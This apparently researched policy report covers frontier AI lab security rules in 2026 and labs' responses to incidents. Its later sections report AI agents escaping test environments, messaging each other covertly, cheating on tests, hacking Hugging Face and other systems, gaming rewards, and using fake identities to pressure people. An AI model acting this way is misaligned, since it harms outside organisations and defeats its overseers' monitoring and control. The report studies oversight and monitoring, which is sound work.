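Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so experts appointed by the AI Office wrote a more detailed voluntary code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, which reduces the company's paperwork. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

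The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has each company set its own "Security Goal", which lists the attackers it intends to stop, rather than fixing a level of attacker that every lab must be able to stop. The list has to include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". A lab whose models can attack computer networks should expect states to want them, but the Code lets the lab decide whether to list states. By contrast, an example framework from METR calls for at least RAND's SL3.

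The AI Office could still object to a goal that is too low. For example, the Code requires protection against insiders, but Anthropic's standard excludes employees who can access the weights from the threats it covers. Anthropic may be complying because it aims to stop other insiders, but an official would have good reason to ask whether it is.

The Code is more specific about methods. A lab must keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and recheck at least every six months who may use them. It must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to those weights. It must also train staff to recognise insider threats and periodically test their integrity, perhaps by having someone pose as a foreign recruiter.

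These rules leave large gaps. An engineer who knows a valuable training method but has no access to the model's weights doesn't need a background check, and neither do most contractors who only rate a model's answers. A lab can replace many of the listed measures with its own alternatives if the alternatives achieve the same purpose. It needs an outside security review only if its internal expertise is "inadequate", and the lab makes the initial judgement. The security duties also lapse once anyone can download a more capable model, which is reasonable because a thief would then gain very little from stealing the weaker one.

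Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and a report on each model. The report covers how the lab's security compares with guidance such as RAND's, so European officials may know more than the public about how secure the labs are. But a lab can redact whatever its country's national security laws forbid it to share. If labs come to depend on classified American defences, the AI Office may be unable to check those defences.

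The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information that month. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act. For a lab with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million. A request doesn't show that a lab has done anything wrong, and it is too early to tell whether these requests have improved security.

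The Code also gives labs two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes, though it might have done so without the law. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation after such a report, so officials may have to rely on the lab's own account.

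### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 mainly holds AI labs to commitments they write themselves. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering "by internal or external parties". The lab chooses how strong that protection should be. The attorney general can sue a lab that breaks its framework or misleads people about its compliance, but the lab can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

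The penalty is tiny for a frontier lab. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute about every 24 minutes. The company would probably worry more about bad publicity and the internal documents a lawsuit could expose.

SB 53 is also weak on theft. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab that found a foreign agency had copied its model might therefore have no duty to tell California. According to GovAI, state officials also said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold.

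On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals to tighten the law. A panel he had convened recommended cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants the state to set baseline standards and to be able to order an emergency shutdown. A shutdown order could stop a model running on its developer's servers, but not a stolen copy abroad. Legislators have yet to enact the proposals.

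Rif Saurous of METR told a California senate hearing that auditors of AI labs are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. The panel suggested that the state could assign auditors rather than let labs choose them. California has already passed two laws that begin to prepare for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

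New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach but adds a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, but only from 2028. At the current pace, a lab could release several more generations of models before the first audit.

### Restrictions on models and contracts

Restrictions can change a lab's behaviour quickly without improving its security. The Commerce Department's June letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days, but nothing public suggests that their weights became harder to steal. Labs can't be sure which part of the government will impose the next restriction. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, thezvi described Commerce as deciding who could use the most powerful model while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge.

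The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, relies on the government's power as a customer. It directs security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Under those policies, AI systems should be secure, reliable and controllable, and no company should be able to disable, degrade or secretly change a system that the armed forces depend on. A lab could therefore lose government work for poor security or for insisting on keeping control of its model.

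Neither side could easily break with the other. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States did not design this technology, can't replicate it and "cannot easily walk away from" it. The memorandum allows waivers of up to a year when an agency needs the company, as it usually will for the best models.

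### Investigations and lawsuits

On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC has long treated it as deception when a company promises good security and doesn't provide it. It usually can't fine a company for a first such offence. These cases often end in a settlement that requires a security programme and regular outside assessments, sometimes for 20 years. The company can face fines if it breaks the settlement.

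A settlement like that could change how a lab works much more than a $1 million penalty would. But the FTC must show that a promise or practice was deceptive or unfair, so it has fewer grounds for a case against a lab that has promised very little. The threat of an investigation may therefore encourage vaguer promises as well as better security.

LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House's new AI task force. Labs may take the task force more seriously because of his dual role, but they may also tell it less if they fear that an admission of weak security will reach investigators.

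In November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks carried out by its agents. If he wins, every lab will have a financial reason to contain its models better. The case may do little to prevent model theft, since it concerns attacks by OpenAI's own agents on other people's systems.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed a voluntary accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the companies' promises "morally binding". The White House was considering giving them legal force, according to a summary in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

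The promises had no published dates until the signatories met officials on 3 December. Each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

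These dates at least let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. The controls the White House described are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the announced milestones covers weight theft or staff vetting, so a company could meet them all and remain below SL3.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The group held its first formal meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle the technology, so its report is due in early or mid-February 2027. The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It commissioned a study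 of AI risks from the president's science advisers and asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents.

The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force had already told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delay. But they have cited no federal law or rule that makes such reports compulsory.

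Its first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the incident before the task force made its demand, so the case doesn't show that the task force has made labs more open.

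Clayton later said that the government had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat. He told an interviewer that developers are responsible when their products hack websites and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). So far, the task force has mostly influenced how labs are expected to report incidents and has not yet affected how they protect weights.

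### Early access and security help

Trump's executive order of 2 June set up an exchange between labs and security agencies. A lab can voluntarily give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The agencies can then run classified tests of how dangerous a model's cyber abilities are, using knowledge of real attacks that the lab lacks. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for this period when planning releases. If open-weight models are four months behind, a lab that waited the full 30 days would lose about a quarter of its lead over them.

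The memorandum that followed three days later offers more direct help with security. It tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to partner with "willing" companies within 120 days. The agencies may share threat intelligence, stage mock attacks, and help vet personnel and protect data centres. They may also support joint security research that companies can't do alone.

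In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the order and the memorandum as a shift toward caution by an administration that had at first given AI companies a fairly free hand. The shift is still limited. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes the partnerships as voluntary, and the memorandum depends on Congress for funding.

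The 120 days ended on 3 October. Neither the labs nor the agencies have published an account of what help the labs received. In December Anthropic was still saying that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more cooperation between government and industry, so any help it had received by then was evidently not enough.

### Why labs can't reach SL5 alone

Governments can give labs classified threat intelligence, which labs can't buy. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an intercepted message that a foreign service has tampered with one model of network switch. A lab without that warning could install the switch in its most secure building, pass every commercial test and still be exposed. Some of the lab's staff need clearances before the agency can warn them, and the agency may withhold details that would reveal how it got the message.

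Labs also lack counterintelligence powers. A company can search its own laptops and dismiss an engineer, but the FBI can get a warrant to listen to a suspected foreign agent's calls and follow the agent to other people the agent has recruited. After the alleged bugging at OpenAI, Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" but did not say a state was behind that case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Most companies would struggle to determine on their own whether a state was behind such a case.

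Private testing also can't fully reproduce an attack by a state. A private red team, which attacks a client's systems to find weaknesses, can use known flaws and perhaps a few zero-days. It can't legally break into the client's suppliers without their permission, while a foreign intelligence service might do so anyway. It also lacks the secret exploits and hardware techniques that a large intelligence agency builds up over decades. Passing a commercial test is therefore good evidence that a lab is protected against criminals, but much weaker evidence that it is protected against a state's best operations.

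### Sella Nevo's plan for a national effort

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, has written an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, proposing a two- to three-year national effort. He wants the government to develop the means to reach SL5 before anyone decides that particular models need it. Otherwise, he argues, the country could discover that a model is vital to its security but still be years from being able to protect it.

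Under Nevo's plan, the National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work. The NSA and CISA would help labs audit their software, while the military research agency DARPA would develop ways to replace insecure code without breaking it. The government would also release some previously withheld technology for protecting hardware against tampering, and create a staff screening process designed for AI companies. Nevo accepts that the screening may require changes to employment law and cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent.

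Every three months the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would carry out mock attacks on strategically important AI systems, using zero-day exploits, physical break-ins and deception. Some of the attackers would start with an employee's login to see how much damage an insider could do. The lab would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. The June memorandum also provides for mock attacks, but only on companies that agree to them, and it doesn't require anyone to fix the weaknesses they reveal.

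The most expensive part is a data centre that meets SL5. Nevo proposes starting with a study of suitable sites, then building small prototypes that can run trained models but not train new ones. These could serve government users or securely hold a model found to be dangerous after training. A full-scale centre would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it and run it with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The June memorandum also calls for high-security computing facilities, but for the government's own AI work.

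Nevo's staged approach avoids spending the largest sum before anyone knows whether the design works. But a lab may decline to use the tools because they slow research or because it doesn't want agencies inside its systems. Nevo leaves open whether the government should later require the tools, pay for them or only make them available.

Government facilities can also be insecure. Hackers stole the records of more than 20 million people from the Office of Personnel Management in a breach announced in 2015, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools the following year. The agencies know far more than the labs about stopping state attackers, but their record is a reason to let independent testers examine a national facility too.

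### Mandates against assistance

Nevo expects the labs to spend too little on security, partly because other people bear much of the harm from a theft. Suppose better protection costs a lab $1 billion a year but saves it $300 million in expected losses and saves everyone else $3 billion. The country as a whole would benefit from the protection, but the lab would lose $700 million. A government can order the lab to buy the protection anyway, or it can cover the $700 million.

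Anne Neuberger, formerly the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, has urged the government to mandate stronger security. A rule that applied to every American lab would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, though not the disadvantage relative to labs abroad. It would also cover companies that decline voluntary help. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports a version of such a mandate, asking governments to require model developers, among others, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also stands to benefit, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small rivals can.

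Federal cybersecurity rules for other industries have run into trouble. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, federal officials issued detailed security rules for pipelines. Operators complained that many of the rules didn't suit their equipment, and a year later officials rewrote them to specify results instead of methods. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to inspections of water systems, but three states sued and the agency withdrew the requirement that October. A mandate for AI labs would need clear legal authority and inspectors who understand the technology.

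That authority would probably have to come from Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could make labs protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models. He thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights, although no case is publicly confirmed. By his count, the new House elected in November has at least 250 Democrats and the new Senate has 56. If all of them voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans. He therefore also suggests adding popular measures to bills Congress has to pass anyway.

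The security level that a rule required would matter more than whether the rule existed. Nobody can yet build SL5, so a lab told to reach it before training another model would have to stop work or persuade an official that it had complied when it hadn't. SL3 depends mostly on measures that companies can already buy or build and that private auditors can test.

Subsidy and partnership suit the higher security levels better because they can supply what labs lack. Nguyen argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work only if companies collaborate with the government and others. But taxpayers would be protecting the property of some very valuable companies, and a lab might spend less of its own money if it received public help. The government could reduce both problems by charging for its services or by helping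 only labs that meet SL3 at their own expense.

Defence contracting already combines government support with security requirements. The memorandum promises labs technical support like that given to defence suppliers, but many of those suppliers also have to meet set security requirements to win contracts. Labs have so far been offered the support without having to meet such requirements. Adding them to labs' contracts would be easier than passing a new law, though a lab with large commercial revenues could refuse the contract.

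Closer partnership also gives the government more control over private labs. An agency that tests a lab's defences learns where the lab keeps its best models and how to get at them. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects systems and breaks into them, so a lab may wonder whether the agency will report every flaw it finds. If the lab depends on a government building to run its strongest model, officials could delay a release or demand a use that the lab opposes. Officials can also put pressure on labs without a public rule, as the NSA did when it privately asked them to suspend their encryption research.

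Some government control may be reasonable for a model that could help an enemy attack hospitals or read secret messages, but the lab and the public should know the limits of that control in advance. Congress could let agencies inspect and test a lab's security, but require a separate, published decision before they restrict the lab's research or take over a model. Since most of the evidence would be secret, Congress could also give a small group of outsiders with security clearances the right to review those decisions.

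## How the labs reacted to the security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Frenkel and colleagues reported that Google had made a similar disclosure by late September. Pauses in training, a withheld release and large movements of staff followed, although one of the biggest changes had come before July.

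### What the models did

OpenAI's agents were taking a very difficult test of hacking skill. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for answers on other companies' computers and found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Of the tasks they discussed during the attack, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks. METR, which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

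The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but they misunderstood how OpenAI marked the test and thought they needed more.

OpenAI blamed both its safeguards and the model, an unreleased one built for research. It had run these internal tests without the protections that customers' versions have. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities.

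On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three simpler incidents, in which Claude models had entered real systems from an outside firm's test environment. Someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said it was offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have explained away signs that their targets were real. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic also found that its models were too willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task, and admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

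Meta also blamed an outside testing firm's misconfiguration, according to a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). The same article describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos internet access, and the model created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

### OpenAI's pauses

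On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. It immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.

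OpenAI took five weeks after its first disclosure to publish its technical report on the incident, which came out on 26 August. Executives at other AI companies pressed for details, and Brockman avoided journalists' questions about the incident at a round table on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026). Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the full details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

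By then OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' later article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

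On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. It described the two-week pause in the past tense, so outsiders had little chance to observe it.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave few figures. The most useful is that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. The new monitoring system covers training and tests with tools for all of OpenAI's more capable models. If it raises a top-level alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are now expected to pause the work.

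Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, was the executive who reportedly moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI has confirmed that it moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but has not confirmed how many.

In September, another research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the July incident, the agents had internet access for 11 days before a security alert led staff to them.

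OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press accounts differ on the reason for the pause and its timing. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, dated the September breach to the 20th and presented it as the trigger. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it says it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the breach happened on 20 September, the pause lasted at most 11 days.

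On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### What outsiders could confirm by November

On 22 October METR and Redwood said that a pilot review earlier that year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The attack on Hugging Face was not an isolated case, as OpenAI had by then also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

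OpenAI tested its improved monitoring by replaying the July attack. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but less so than it sounds, because OpenAI had used what it learned from that same attack to make the monitor better at spotting this type of behaviour. The September breach is better evidence because it was new, though much less elaborate.

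The early November post about Cathedral, which Mediafax reproduced, described the work as part of OpenAI's "next internal security sprint" but gave no date or target for it. The post appeared three weeks after prosecutors announced charges against the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, and OpenAI didn't say whether the two were connected.

### Anthropic's changes before and after July

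Anthropic began its largest reassignment of staff in early April, before the July incidents, although it described the move in a post about them on 31 August. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

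Anthropic addressed the risk of theft directly by reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights, and by setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It calls the effort proactive. Contractors gained unauthorised use of Mythos Preview that same month, and this smaller incident may have added to the urgency, but Anthropic dates the decision to early April and doesn't mention an incident in its account.

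Anthropic had also acted on early signs of bad behaviour in training. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing the model gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the sets of practice tasks from which models learn) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairs.

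This work did not cover evaluations, where the July incidents happened. Anthropic says it overlooked them, especially those that other organisations ran. It generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. Both had resumed by 31 August, and Anthropic had asked outside testers to seal their environments, check them before each evaluation and monitor the model throughout. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic didn't say in its post when those would resume.

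Anthropic commented on OpenAI's pause before disclosing its own. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused part of its own training for "several weeks". That phrase normally means more than twelve days, so the pause had probably already begun when Axios published the claim.

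### Meta, Google and xAI

Much less is public about how the other labs responded. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Google disclosed an incident, though its response has received little coverage. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, but this endorsement didn't commit xAI to a particular change. Labs may have made changes without announcing them, so this limited record is a poor basis for ranking the companies.

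### The letter and the essay

By mid-August people across the industry had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios said the frontier companies had joined forces to sign it, while Anthropic describes it as a letter from some of its senior leaders and many of its employees that called for more coordination on pace. The difference matters because an employee's signature doesn't commit the employer to anything.

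Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of pacing. A lab can decide on its own to put safety ahead of speed, as both companies did when they paused. Pacing the whole field requires companies and governments to coordinate in a way that others can verify. Anthropic wants a "lawful" mechanism for this, which is necessary because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could break competition law.

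On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination within the industry and finally cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't depend on anyone else. Sam Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would match that commitment, giving outsiders "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

### Are the evaluators in place?

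On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its findings. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said the team had six people, who could not audit a frontier lab. He compared them with the resident teams of examiners at large banks. His point is fair if the task is to check everything, but six people could still test a few important claims thoroughly.

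Anthropic has also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is harder to defend, because Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and the two firms already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess.

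OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

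These terms give the assessors less access than an employee would have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This rule is most likely to deter employees with a complaint about management, such as the two whose warnings executives had set aside before the July attack.

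Apollo did win some protection in its terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

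Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and approves of the four organisations, but thinks it plainly doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak agrees. He was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack, and is one of three safety employees the company later dismissed. He wrote that Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

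Some restrictions on embedded evaluators have a reasonable security purpose. Evaluators have inside access that a spy could exploit, and their defences may be weaker than the lab's. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year and later probed its infrastructure systematically, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A lab trying to limit access to its secrets has reason to keep evaluators out of company-wide chat channels, but much less reason to control which employees may speak to them.

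Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence development decisions. It is too early to tell whether they will, because Apollo's four-month assignment runs until about March 2027. The assignments announced at OpenAI cover how models behave and whether safeguards catch misbehavior, not how well the company protects its model weights from theft or vets its staff.

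### Triggers and responses

| Lab and trigger | Action | Delay | Duration | Cost borne | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: its own view that exposure was outgrowing defences, April | Moved about 150 product engineers and paused most new features | None known | Most teams finished by early summer | Delayed products | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: flawed training tasks, spring | Froze changes to training environments | Not stated | About a month | Slower work on training tasks | Anthropic |
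| OpenAI: link to the Hugging Face attack, 20 July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Almost none | Varied; many Astra runs still paused on 18 August | Delayed research | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: the same attack and Astra's early test results | Paused training of models meant for release and held back its largest run | Under a month | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Delayed training, extra computing for monitoring | OpenAI |
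| OpenAI: no single trigger reported, August | Moved a quarter of production engineers to security | Unknown | Unknown | Less engineering time for other work | One unnamed source; OpenAI confirms only that it moved staff |
| Anthropic: its models' intrusions, July | Paused outside cyber tests and higher-risk training | Under a month | Tests resumed by 31 August; some training still paused then | Delayed tests and training | Anthropic |
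| OpenAI: model in training reached the internet, September | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its best models | Days, on most accounts | Training resumed on 1 October | Delayed training | OpenAI, through Reuters |
| OpenAI: internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved the October release | Acted before release | Unknown | Delayed sales | Press report |
| Meta: safety and security concerns | Delayed Muse | Unknown | Unknown | Later release | Zuckerberg |

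OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also stop customers' legitimate activity by mistaking it for misuse, even when the task had nothing to do with cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Do incidents move labs faster than warnings?

OpenAI offers the best comparison because it had both a warning and an incident involving the same problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Nobody escalated this effectively, and about eight weeks passed before OpenAI understood how serious it was. Once the company connected its agents to the attack, it immediately stopped the riskiest work. The two employees' earlier emails about monitoring also fit this pattern.

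But the May warning never reached the leaders who handled the later response, so poor communication partly explains that delay. In early July, the agents' activity also knocked out an internal service at OpenAI. Staff repaired it and resumed the tests within days, without understanding what the agents had been doing. A lab changes little after an incident if its leaders take it for an ordinary fault. The July attack was different because it harmed another company and soon became public.

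Anthropic, the main counterexample, moved its engineers, froze its training environments and discarded three days of training before any of the July disclosures. A lab can evidently act on a warning when its leadership believes it. Anthropic's spring effort was also larger than any it reported after July, at least in the number of people it disclosed moving.

Incidents may also make labs take later warnings more seriously. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of test results and apparently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for the same reason, though neither model had attacked anyone. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have made these decisions a year earlier, when its safety framework already called for safeguards at the Critical level.

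OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic reported its three intrusions nine days later. According to Anadolu Agency, they dated back to April. Anthropic probably could have found them sooner if it had looked.

These cases can't settle the question. They cover a handful of decisions at two companies, and the evidence is biased towards ignored warnings because reporters went looking for them after the attack. If a lab acted on a warning and nothing went wrong, outsiders may never hear about the warning or the response. The labs themselves also reported most of the actions in the table, and neither company has published enough to show how much work actually stopped.

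The labs faced several other pressures at about the same time. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating, and the labs signed the White House Accord in September. California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents, in the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but the statement it quotes says only that the programme also supports OpenAI's commitments under the accord.

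The planned stock-market listings could either discourage or encourage stronger security. The Indian Express notes that extra security can slow AI development and complicate the offerings, which gives managers a reason to keep pauses short. But investors may also be wary of a company whose agents have broken into the systems of more than one other organisation. A two-week pause, announced when it is nearly over, reassures them with little delay to development. The listings therefore make it harder to tell how much of the response the labs would maintain if it required a longer and more expensive delay.
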